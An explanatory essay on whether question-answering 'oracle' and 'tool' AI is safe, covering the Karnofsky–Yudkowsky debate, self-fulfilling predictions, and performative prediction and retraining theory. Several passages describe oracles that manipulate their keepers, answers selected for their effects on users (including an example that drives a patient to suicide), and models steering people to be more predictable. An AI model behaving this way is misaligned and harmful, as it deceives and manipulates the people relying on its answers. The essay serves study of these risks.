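# Predictions that change their own outcomes, and whether AI that only answers questions is safe

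## The proposal to build AI that only answers questions

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system meant to affect the world only through its answers. A closely related idea is tool AI, which computes and reports but leaves every decision and action to people. Researchers contrast both with agents, which choose actions to pursue a goal and carry them out themselves. For example, a route planner that displays three ways to the airport is a tool, while a self-driving car that takes one of them is an agent.

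The proposal to build only oracles and tools comes from a worry about very capable agents. If engineers give such an agent a slightly wrong goal, it may pursue that goal efficiently and do great damage in the process. An answer-only system seems to avoid this danger because it performs no actions, so a mistake has no effect until somebody uses the answer. It also has no goal about the state of the world, so deceiving its users would serve no purpose. And a person can reject a bad suggestion before it has any effect.

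But people ask questions in order to use the answers, and using an answer can change what it describes. Whether answer-only systems are safe depends a good deal on how this happens.

### Prediction, scoring and training

Most of the systems at issue are predictors. A prediction is a claim about something the predictor cannot observe, and it usually includes a number, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a scan shows a tumour.

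A scoring rule grades a prediction once the outcome is known. One common rule counts an event as 1 and its absence as 0, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. If the true chance is 70%, this honest forecast scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, while an exaggerated forecast of 90% scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The honest forecast does better, assuming that forecasts don't affect whether it rains.

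A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, from a handful in a simple medical risk score to many billions in a large language model. A training program repeatedly runs the formula on past examples, automatically scores the results, and slightly adjusts the parameters to improve the score. Nobody has to write a goal into the formula. The result is a set of parameter values that scored well on the examples.

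Language models also begin as predictors of the next fragment of text, which is why Rubi and Johannes, two researchers writing on the AI Alignment Forum, count generative models as a kind of oracle. They point out that no outcome in historical data depended on the new model's own forecasts, so training on that data doesn't determine what the model will do once people start reading its forecasts.

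### Oracles and tools in 2012

The name "oracle AI" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box*. They started from the premise that machine intelligence could exceed the human level, and that a far more intelligent system with flawed goals would have great power over the future. They treated restricting an AI to answering questions as one possible way to control it, and discussed what this would require: physical confinement ("boxing"), a check on which questions are safe to ask, and some defence against an oracle that manipulates its keepers. They found considerable challenges even in this narrow design.

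That picture assumes that whatever is in the box needs containing. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this assumption unnecessary. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, criticized a research charity that hoped to build a "Friendly" AI, meaning an agent with safe goals. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred experts had checked the agent's goals, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct course. He thought tools looked much safer and complained that the institute had hardly discussed them.

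Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. He described the general case as two steps. The program first calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. Then a tool summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent executes the action. If programmers can separate the steps, they can program the summary and leave out the execution. Neither calculating nor summarising involves an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a deceptive summary. If more data would help, the tool could report that too, and people could decide whether to collect it.

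*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, argued that the proposal sounds simple only in English. A program that implemented it would need four components that nobody knew how to build: one to work out what the user wants, one to predict the consequences of actions, one to search for plans and one to explain the chosen plan. The search cannot try every plan, so its result depends on the shortcuts it uses as well as on the user's wishes.

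Yudkowsky saw even more difficulty in having the AI explain its answers. A chess computer can justify a pawn move only with a tree of billions of positions. If a program proposes a DNA sequence for a cancer drug, its users may be unable to check even that the resulting protein would fold as predicted. Someone also has to specify what a good explanation is, and Yudkowsky illustrated this problem with an example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and close, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. A program scored on the accuracy of its users' resulting beliefs could give answers like this one, which help to make themselves true. A program scored on good results instead could give useful but false answers.

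The two disagreed about Karnofsky's second step. Google Maps draws its route from a fixed template and does not choose the drawing for its effect on the driver. As long as that is true, the reporting cannot produce a case like the patient's. Such a case could arise when a plan is too complicated to show in full, because something must then choose what to leave out, and the obvious way to automate that choice is to score explanations by how readers respond. Neither man had a system to test this on. Yudkowsky said in a comment under Karnofsky's post that he did not mean to deny completely that tools might be safer.

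Developers have since built chatbots that somewhat resemble the proposed AI. They train these chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers, and the essayist Gwern Branwen observes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that fluent but wrong text easily fools raters.

### Why users would turn tools into agents

Gwern's main argument concerns what people will choose to build. It has an economic half and a technical half.

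The economic half of the argument is that human supervision adds delay and error. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, improving the program can at most double its speed, and a rival without a supervisor wins. The supervisor may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 the humans' own mistakes increasingly decided games, even mistakes as simple as clicking on the wrong square. Customers would also rather have a task done for them than be told how to do it.

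Gwern argues that agents will also be better than tools at answering questions. A system that can choose which data to gather, which experiment to run or how long to compute learns more than one limited to a fixed dataset. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, began by predicting the moves of human players and became superhuman only by playing against itself. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should at least match any tool. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* argues that if a tool is asked for the best plan within its owner's resources, that plan may well be to use the tool itself as an agent, since it is the most capable resource the owner has.

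Some of what Gwern counts as action is harmless from Karnofsky's point of view. For example, a network that spends more computation on one corner of a photograph affects nothing outside the computer. Gwern's argument is also only about whether tools will stay tools, and a tool that did might still be safe. Gwern's essay lists Eric Drexler as a dissenter, who argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win commercially despite the advantages of agency.

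So far the market has developed as Gwern predicted. AI laboratories are making their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The main current programme to build non-agentic AI is Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and give probabilities for answers without pursuing goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, an organisation in Montreal, to build it with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero now has a formal safety case for a version that would monitor and block other AI systems, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't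 govern is another AI* (2026).

### Four ways an answer has effects

Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example of a tool, only gives directions, but Gwern points out that so many drivers follow them that the traffic changes. Following the directions can even make driving worse for everyone, when each driver takes the route that is quickest for one car and together they clog it. An answer can have effects in at least four ways, which call for different remedies.

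A prediction can affect its own outcome by changing what people believe. Rubi and Johannes imagine a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it forecasts a rise, people buy and prices go up. If it forecasts a fall, they sell and prices go down, so either forecast would be correct. They also cite real prediction markets (sites where people bet on future events) on whether a named person will find a romantic partner. A low probability may suggest that the person has some hidden flaw and put off people who might otherwise have got in touch.

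A decision-maker may act on the AI's answer. Suppose a doctor treats a patient early because a score marks the patient as high-risk, and the predicted illness never develops. The forecast now looks wrong, though it may be the reason the patient stayed well. The decision-maker can also be a program. If one AI system estimates the danger of another's next action, and a program blocks any action rated above some threshold, the estimate takes effect without a person reviewing it.

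When payment depends on a model's answer, the people being measured have a reason to change their results, either by doing better work or by changing what gets counted. For example, Medicare, the American public health insurer for people over 65, pays less to hospitals whose patients return more often than a statistical model predicts.

Developers may also train the next model on data that the old model's predictions have already changed. For example, Google Maps collects routes and traffic conditions from its users' phones, but its earlier directions helped determine how busy those roads were.

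A prediction can change its own outcome through belief, decision or payment even if the system has no goals or intentions. The same effects would follow if a clerk computed the number by hand from a printed formula, because they depend on how people and institutions respond. Retraining doesn't need intention to begin either, but unlike the other three, it carries the effects of past answers back into the system's own parameters. If forecasts that moved their outcomes tended to score well, training could favour more of them, so it would matter exactly how the developers score and update the model.

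### Two meanings of "safe"

People who call an oracle safe may mean either of two things. One is that the system does not seek to influence the world. A system seeks influence, in this sense, if it selects its answers partly based on the effects each would have, which does not require an inner life. Whether a system does this is a fact about the system and its training. Karnofsky was claiming that tools do not seek influence when he said that they have no reason to deceive. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle that does not seek influence "consequence-blind".

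The other meaning is that using the system does not cause harm. That also depends on who asks the question, who reads the answer, who makes money from it, and whether anybody can check it. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, Bostrom warns that an oracle that works exactly as intended could still give its operator enormous power, which the operator might misuse.

Whether a system tries to influence people is a separate question from whether it harms them. A risk score with five parameters has no goals, but a hospital that follows it blindly can still hurt patients. Conversely, a system might select its answers for their influence and do no damage because nobody reads them. One design, the counterfactual oracle, rewards the system only when nobody reads its answers.

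Later sections use separate evidence to test each meaning. Medical risk scores and Medicare's readmission penalty provide evidence about harm from use, since nobody suspects those formulas of trying to influence anyone. A separate question, about scoring rules, is whether training for accuracy can produce a predictor that selects answers for their effects. Most proposed oracle designs are attempts to answer it.

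## How a public prediction changes its own outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), he reasoned that people act on an authoritative forecast once it is public, and that their actions change the economy it described. Morgenstern thought predictions about society in general had this problem.

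Two decades later, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described false predictions that come true because people believe them. In his fictional example, a rumour spreads that a solvent bank is insolvent, so depositors withdraw their savings and the bank fails. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict. In a footnote, he called a prediction that prevents its own fulfilment a "suicidal prophecy".

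Merton's main concern was racism. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and many other jobs, thousands of Black workers had little choice but to take the jobs of men on strike, which seemed to prove the unionists right. Merton's evidence that the exclusion came first was that Black strikebreaking had almost disappeared in industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers.

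The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father. Oedipus leaves home to avoid this, and on the way he fights and kills a stranger who is his real father.

It is hard to show that a particular prediction fulfilled itself, because the outcome might have happened anyway. A bank that fails after a rumour, for example, may have been insolvent all along. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) proposes asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. The best way to find out is to give people different information at random. In one such experiment, listeners were more likely to download a song if they believed it was popular. Biggs thinks these experiments understate the effect, because participants often suspect the researchers are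 deceiving them.

### The reaction function

Suppose a forecaster announces that an event has probability *q*. The reaction function *f* gives the event's probability after the announcement, *f*(*q*). For predictions about Halley's comet, *f* is constant because the announcement makes no difference. If *f* rises with *q*, announcing a higher probability makes the event more likely, as in a bank run, and if *f* falls, it makes the event less likely.

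As an example, imagine that an agency publishes the probability that a shaky bank will fail this year, and that the reaction function is

*f*(*q*) = 0.3 + 0.5*q*.

If the agency announces a probability of 0, the bank has a 0.3 chance of failing. Each 0.1 that the agency adds to its forecast raises the actual chance by 0.05, because more depositors leave. A forecast of 0.2 is too low, since it produces a chance of 0.4, and a forecast of 0.9 is too high, since it produces a chance of 0.75. A prediction is self-consistent if it is still correct once the agency has announced it. This requires *q* = 0.3 + 0.5*q*, where *q* is the announced probability, so the only self-consistent prediction is 0.6.

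The correct forecast is worse for the bank than a mistaken one. If the agency announces a 60% chance of failure, the bank has a 60% chance of failing. If it mistakenly announced 20%, the chance would be only 40%.

### Why some announcement comes true

The first mathematical replies to Morgenstern came in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) considered price forecasts. That same year, Herbert Simon considered election polls, which can attract voters to the leading candidate or to the one who is behind. They showed that at least one prediction is self-consistent if the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the announcement makes only a small change in the outcome.

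A graph shows why. The announced probability runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, and the resulting probability runs from 0 to 1 up the side. The announcement and the result are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so any point where the reaction function meets this diagonal is a self-consistent prediction.

The reaction function is a curve that runs from the left edge of the square to the right edge. The diagonal runs from the bottom left corner to the top right corner, so the curve cannot start below it or end above it. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore touch the diagonal at some point. In the bank example, the curve is a straight line that rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and crosses the diagonal at 0.6.

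The difference *f*(*q*) − *q* is at least zero when *q* = 0 and at most zero when *q* = 1. If *f* is continuous, the difference must therefore be zero for some *q* from 0 to 1, by the intermediate value theorem from calculus. Forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods, need a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events lie in private prediction, which means working out what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. But their proof shows only that a correct public prediction exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that to find it, a forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. For example, suppose the bank's depositors react only half as strongly as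 the agency expects, so the true function is 0.3 + 0.25*q*. The self-consistent prediction is then 40%, and if the agency announces 60%, the failure rate will be 45%.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

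### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Unlike predicting a bank run, predicting a traffic jam makes it less likely. If an app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. Suppose the chance of a jam is 0.8 − 0.6*q* when the app announces a chance of *q*. If it announces 0.8, many drivers stay away and the real chance is only 0.32. If it announces 0.2, the real chance is 0.68. Both forecasts make themselves wrong, as Morgenstern expected, but a forecast of 0.5 is exactly right. There is always exactly one correct forecast when the real chance falls continuously as the announced chance rises.

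Palacio-Vera attributes the difference between the two cases to how people respond to one another. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a busy road. In Palacio-Vera's model, people also revise their expectations after each mistake, and a group with many hermits settles into a stable pattern. A forecaster who can predict that pattern privately can also announce it correctly, even without knowing how many people will believe the announcement. In a group made up only of trackers, a public forecast can come true if everybody believes it, even if the forecaster had no correct private forecast.

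The argument from the graph fails if the reaction function jumps. Suppose the app sends drivers to other roads whenever it predicts a jam with a probability above 50%. The chance of a jam is 10% when the app diverts drivers and 90% when it doesn't. Any forecast up to 50% is therefore too low, and any higher forecast is too high. The curve jumps across the diagonal without touching it, so no single number is self-consistent.

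Jumps like this are common where institutions use cut-offs. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold. A student just below the threshold gets help that a nearly identical student just above it does not.

### When several answers are correct

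The opposite problem is having too many self-consistent predictions. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. A high probability brings in money and makes everyone work harder, while a low one does the reverse. In this example, if the oracle announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the startup's chance of success becomes the number announced.

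On the graph, this reaction function crosses the diagonal three times. A curve can cross the diagonal more than once only if it somewhere rises faster than the diagonal, so that a change in the announcement there produces a larger change in the outcome. In the bank example, the outcome moves only half as far as the announcement, so the curve crosses only once.

Of the founder's three answers, only 0.8 is unstable. The curve's slope near 0.8 is about 1.17, so the reaction magnifies small errors. If the oracle announces 0.81, the real chance becomes about 0.812. If people keep revising their expectations to match the real chance, it rises until it reaches 0.9. If the oracle announces 0.79, the real chance becomes about 0.788, and the same process lowers it to 0.1. The slopes at 0.1 and 0.9 are about 0.49 and 0.79. Because these are below 1, the reaction shrinks small errors, and expectations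 return to 0.1 or 0.9.

Stability rules out 0.8 but leaves a choice between 0.1 and 0.9. Both forecasts are accurate, since about 10% of founders who hear 0.1 will succeed, as will about 90% of those who hear 0.9. They also get the same average score under the squared-error rule, because a self-consistent forecast of *q* averages *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.09 in both cases. Yet the choice between them largely determines whether the company succeeds.

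In Heitzig's example, the startup's chance of success would be 0.4 if the oracle said nothing. Announcing 0.4 isn't neutral, because it lowers the real chance to about 0.31, so the forecast is wrong as soon as the founder and her investors read it. If the oracle then announced 0.31, the real chance would fall to about 0.23, and repeating this correction would eventually bring it to 0.1. The same procedure started from 0.85 would lead to 0.9. The starting point therefore decides whether the startup is likely to succeed, and somebody has to choose it.

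Heitzig concludes that the oracle's influence is acceptable, since people consult oracles to act on the answers. But a capable system could learn to choose its answers to bring about outcomes it favours. To prevent this, Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values determined by a rule fixed in advance.

### Finding calibrated predictions

The proofs from the 1950s gave no efficient way to find a correct public prediction. Perdomo provides one that works even when the reaction function jumps. The predictions it finds are calibrated: roughly speaking, of the events to which the forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Perdomo also requires the forecasts to pass a list of further tests, for instance that they are right on average among smokers as well as among everybody. Each test is a function *c* of a person's known features *x* and the forecast *p*. If *y* is the outcome,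 the forecasts pass when the average of

*c*(*x*, *p*) × (*y* − *p*)

is close to zero. For the test in which *c* is always 1, this just means that the average forecast matches the average outcome.

The program forecasts one case at a time and receives each outcome before making the next forecast. For each forecast it might make, it adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to errors on similar people and with similar forecasts. It chooses the forecast for which this total is zero. If the total is positive for a forecast of 0 and negative for a forecast of 1, it must be zero somewhere in between, and a simple search finds where. Otherwise, the program forecasts 0 or 1, whichever will tend to cancel the earlier errors.

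The pencil argument applies here too, but the curve is now the total of past errors. The programmer can make sure that this curve is continuous, as the argument requires, and the public's reaction doesn't have to be. The method would work even against an opponent who saw each forecast before choosing the outcome, and no reaction function can be worse than that. After *n* cases the program has used *n* forecasting rules, and for each new person it picks one of them at random. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes about four times as many cases.

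Perdomo's theorem assumes that outcomes lie within a fixed range and that a forecast may change the outcome but not the features it was based on. For example, a forecast of heart disease may change whether a patient becomes ill, but not how much the patient smoked in the past. The theorem also assumes that each outcome depends on that person's own features and forecast, and that the way people react stays the same throughout. The forecaster needs many cases to learn from, so the method is little help to an oracle facing a question that will come up only once.

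Calibration also guarantees less than it seems to. In the traffic example, the app could randomly announce 50% on half of the days and 50.1% on the rest. Jams would then occur on 90% of the days with a 50% forecast and 10% of the others, or half of all days. The forecasts look excellent if 50% and 50.1% are treated as the same number, but checking them separately shows that each is off by about 40 percentage points. Perdomo's general result for finite lists of tests covers only tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and these barely distinguish 50% from 50.1%.

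Perdomo also shows that calibrated predictions can be bad ones. In one example, an event's real probability is 0.01 higher than the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 lower if it is more than 0.5. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but has an average squared error of 0.25, about the worst possible in this example. A forecast of 0 makes the event happen 1% of the time, a forecast of 1 makes it happen 99% of the time, and both have an average squared error of only 0.01.

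The forecaster would not find the better options in its own data. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, Perdomo proves that a predictor that passes a suitable list of tests is also performatively stable, meaning that no rival model in the comparison better fits the data the predictor produces. Retraining on those data therefore need not help.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to both match outcomes and steer them. But if the event in this example were a heart attack, forecasts of 0 and 1 would still be equally accurate, even though 1% of patients would have one after a forecast of 0 and 99% after a forecast of 1.

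## Retraining a model on outcomes it has changed

An agency that knows how the bank will react to each forecast can calculate that 60% is the only forecast that will come true. Developers of machine learning models rarely know how people will react. They release a model, and when its accuracy falls, they retrain it on newer data. This works well if the data changed for an unrelated reason. But if the model itself changed the data, the retrained model may change the data again, and the process may never end.

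Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) studied this problem in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field. Their opening example is a lender that predicts which borrowers will default and charges risky applicants a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. The training data for the lender's next model then include defaults that the previous model helped to cause.

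### The data that a model produces

Standard theory in machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, so each combination of features and outcome occurs with a fixed frequency. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption. They write θ for a model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. *D*, the "distribution map", is like the reaction function, but it describes a whole population and allows features to change as well as outcomes. For example, loan applicants might change their features by closing some credit cards to get a better score, and a high interest rate might change their outcomes by pushing them into default.

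Suppose the agency publishes a single forecast each year for a large group of similar banks, since one bank would give it too little data for retraining. Each bank fails with probability 0.3 + 0.5θ, where θ is the published number. The agency's model has θ as its only parameter, and *D*(θ) describes a year in which a share 0.3 + 0.5θ of the banks fails.

Let Risk(θ, *D*) be the average error, or "loss", of model θ on data from distribution *D*. The performative risk of a model is

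PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(θ)).

This is the model's average error on the data that result from deploying it. θ appears twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the outcomes they are compared with.

A model θₛ is performatively stable if

Risk(θₛ, *D*(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, *D*(θₛ)) for every θ.

In words, no other model fits the stable model's own data better, so retraining gives the same model again.

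A model θₒ is performatively optimal if

Risk(θₒ, *D*(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) for every θ.

The comparison uses different data for each model: the data that would have followed from deploying it. The optimal model has the lowest error on its own data.

A developer can check whether a model is stable by collecting data, retraining, and seeing whether the model changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that no such check exists for optimality, because data from one deployment generally don't show how people would have reacted to a different model.

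### When retraining converges

Retraining is a loop. The developer deploys a model θ₀, collects data from *D*(θ₀), finds the model θ₁ with the lowest error on those data, deploys θ₁, and starts again. In symbols,

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest Risk(θ, *D*(θₜ)).

Each round treats the latest data as if they would stay the same after the next deployment.

Under squared error, the best single forecast for a group of banks is the share of them that failed. Suppose the agency first announces 0. Then 30% of the banks fail, so the retrained model announces 0.3. The next year 45% fail, and the following forecasts are 0.45, 0.525, 0.5625 and so on, approaching the stable value of 0.6. Each round halves the remaining gap, so after ten rounds the forecast is within 0.001 of the stable value.

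Perdomo and colleagues proved a theorem about when retraining settles down like this. It involves three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, measures how strongly the data react to the model. If the parameters change by a distance *d*, the data distribution moves by at most ε*d*. The theorem measures this movement by the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance by which data points must shift to turn one distribution into the other. In the bank example, ε is 0.5, the slope of the reaction function.
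- Strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best-fitting parameters. The graph of a strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl, and a larger γ means a narrower bowl.
- Smoothness, β, limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. The slope determines which way training moves the parameters, and how hard it pushes them.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. After *k* rounds, the distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the starting distance.

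The proof traces how a change in the model affects the next round of retraining. If the parameters move by a distance *d*, the data move by at most ε*d*, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βε*d*. If the loss is bowl-shaped with curvature γ, the best fit then moves by at most βε*d*/γ. When εβ/γ is less than 1, each change in the model causes a smaller change in the next round, so the changes shrink toward zero.

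For squared error in the bank example, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges as long as ε is below 1. With ε at 0.5, the gap halves in each round, which is the rate given by the theorem. If ε were 0.9, retraining would still converge, but shrinking a gap of 0.6 to less than 0.001 could take 61 rounds instead of ten. That would be 61 years for an agency that retrains once a year, and the theorem assumes that depositors react in the same way throughout.

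If people react too strongly, retraining may never settle. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is 1 − *q* when an app announces *q*, so that ε is 1. If the app starts at 0.2, jams occur on 80% of days, and retraining changes the forecast to 0.8. Jams then occur on 20% of days, so retraining changes it back to 0.2. The forecast keeps alternating, even though 0.5 would be stable. If the reaction jumps at a cut-off, there may be no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 for forecasts below one half and 0 for all others, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

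Retraining can also fail when people barely react, if the loss isn't strongly convex. In another of the paper's examples, the loss is a straight line, so the best fit is always at one end of the allowed range. Even a tiny reaction in the data tilts the line the other way, so retraining jumps back and forth between the two ends. The paper also proves that if any one of the theorem's conditions is dropped, there are problems on which retraining never converges.

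Retraining can still converge on some problems that break a condition. The paper also simulates a lender, using data on 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset. The simulated applicants adjusted three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk, but their actual defaults stayed the same. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change little and diverged when they could change a lot. A variant that takes only one small training step per deployment also converged for low values of ε, even though every value tested was too high for the paper's guarantee for that method to apply.

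### Why a stable model can be a poor one

In the bank example, the stable forecast of 60% is exactly right, but it doesn't have the lowest error:

| Forecast | Share of banks that fail | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.28 |
| 60% (stable) | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% (optimal) | 80% | 0.20 |

The performative risk is 0.3 − 0.1θ, so the error keeps falling as the forecast rises. A forecast of 100% is too high, since only 80% of the banks fail. But the extreme forecast causes more banks to fail, and outcomes are easier to predict when they are nearly all the same. A forecaster who cared only about this score would therefore have a reason to exaggerate.

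Retraining doesn't reveal this. While the agency announces 60%, its data show 60% of banks failing, so a forecast of 100% has an error of 0.4 on those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data collected after its deployment never contradict it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* measures how much the loss can change when the data change. If people hardly react to a model, ε is small and a stable model is close to optimal. For the banks, the limit is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4. Forecasts only run from 0 to 1, so the guarantee isn't very useful here.

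Retraining can converge to the worst model available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that this can happen when ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β, a range in which the convergence theorem still applies. It also happens in the bank example if depositors react more strongly, so that the chance of failure is 0.125 + 0.75θ. Retraining then leads to a forecast of 50%, which is correct but has an average error of 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would each have an average error of only 0.125.

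Miller and colleagues also found that the performative risk is bowl-shaped if ε is below half of γ/β and the data respond to changes in the model in a suitably regular way. A developer can then find the optimum more easily, by trying small changes to the model and keeping those that reduce the error after deployment. For some simple kinds of reaction, this works however strongly the model affects the data.

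None of these definitions depends on whether the outcomes are good. In the first bank example, whenever the error falls, more banks fail. Retraining would converge in the same way if the event were a welcome one, such as recovery from an illness, so we can't tell from convergence whether the result is good.

Accuracy and welfare can also conflict when people's choices depend on one another. In *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which a group must cooperate to avoid a shared loss. The players hear a forecast of what the group will do and use the accuracy of past forecasts to decide whether to trust it. Searching for stable, accurate predictions was likely to lead to the worst outcome for the group. A forecast that few people will cooperate can be accurate because it discourages cooperation. The researchers found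 better compromises between accuracy and welfare, but only by assuming that the forecaster knew how the players form their beliefs.

### Learning about people and steering them

A firm can reduce its prediction errors by learning more about people or by making them easier to predict. Suppose that φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement. The performative risk of the replacement is

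PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))].

The part before the brackets is the new model's error on today's data, and ordinary training reduces it. The part in brackets is the change in error that comes from changing the data. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) call this steering in *Performative Power*. If the agency replaces its forecast of 60% with 100%, the error on today's data is 0.4. Steering contributes −0.2, so the total is 0.2.

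Their main example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each channel. The platform can study viewers' tastes to improve its predictions. It can also reward channels for producing similar videos every week, which makes their audiences more predictable, or recommend addictive videos that keep people watching.

How much a firm can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues call this its performative power and define it as

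*P* = the maximum over *f* of the average over *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))].

Here *u* is a person who uses the service, *z*(*u*) is that person's current data, and *z_f*(*u*) is what the data would be if the firm took action *f*, such as deploying a new model. E is the expected value, and "dist" is the investigator's chosen measure of change, such as the difference in hours watched. Performative power is therefore the largest average change that any action available to the firm could cause.

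Under mild conditions on the loss, the extra accuracy a firm can gain from steering is at most a constant times its performative power, *P*. A firm with no performative power can't do better than fitting its current data well. "Performative Power" compares such a firm to a small company that has to accept the market price. In the paper's theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each user. If two firms offer interchangeable services, competition can reduce the power of both to zero.

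Researchers can measure performative power by experiment, without knowing how the firm's algorithm works. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomised study from 2024 that used a browser extension to rearrange search results. Consistently moving the top result down changed the traffic to it by as much as 66%. From this they estimate, as a thought experiment, how much of a shopping site's traffic Google could influence. They assume that 80% of the site's visitors come from Google Search and that 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and they use 0.8 × 66% as a cautious figure for the effect of ranking. Multiplying these gives about 30%.

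Training a model on past data doesn't optimise it to influence people, because the training treats the data as fixed. But if a developer releases several versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest error after release, the selection favours versions that make people more predictable, even if nobody intends this and no version has a goal.

### Relaxing the assumptions

In the original framework, deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. Real borrowers, however, may take years to adapt to a new credit score. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions in which the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. For example, only some of the applicants might respond each year. Retraining still converges if the combined effect of the model and the previous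 data is weak enough, but a model that is right for the final state may be wrong for years before the data reach that state.

The original framework also lets people react to the exact parameters of a model, although most people only see its predictions. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, assume instead that two models with the same predictions produce the same data. The loss then only has to be bowl-shaped as a function of the predictions, which is often true for neural networks, even though their loss is almost never bowl-shaped as a function of the parameters. Other researchers allow losses that are not bowl-shaped in either sense, but prove only that training approaches a point where small adjustments no longer help much.

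When several firms train models on the same population, each firm's data depend on all the firms' models. Simultaneous retraining can still converge if the population reacts weakly, but Kehrenberg and colleagues also report work in which it becomes chaotic. Generative models raise a similar problem when their output ends up in later training data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof that retraining on such data converges if the share of generated material is small enough. Researchers worry that too much generated material would cause later models to lose important parts of the original data, a failure known as model collapse.

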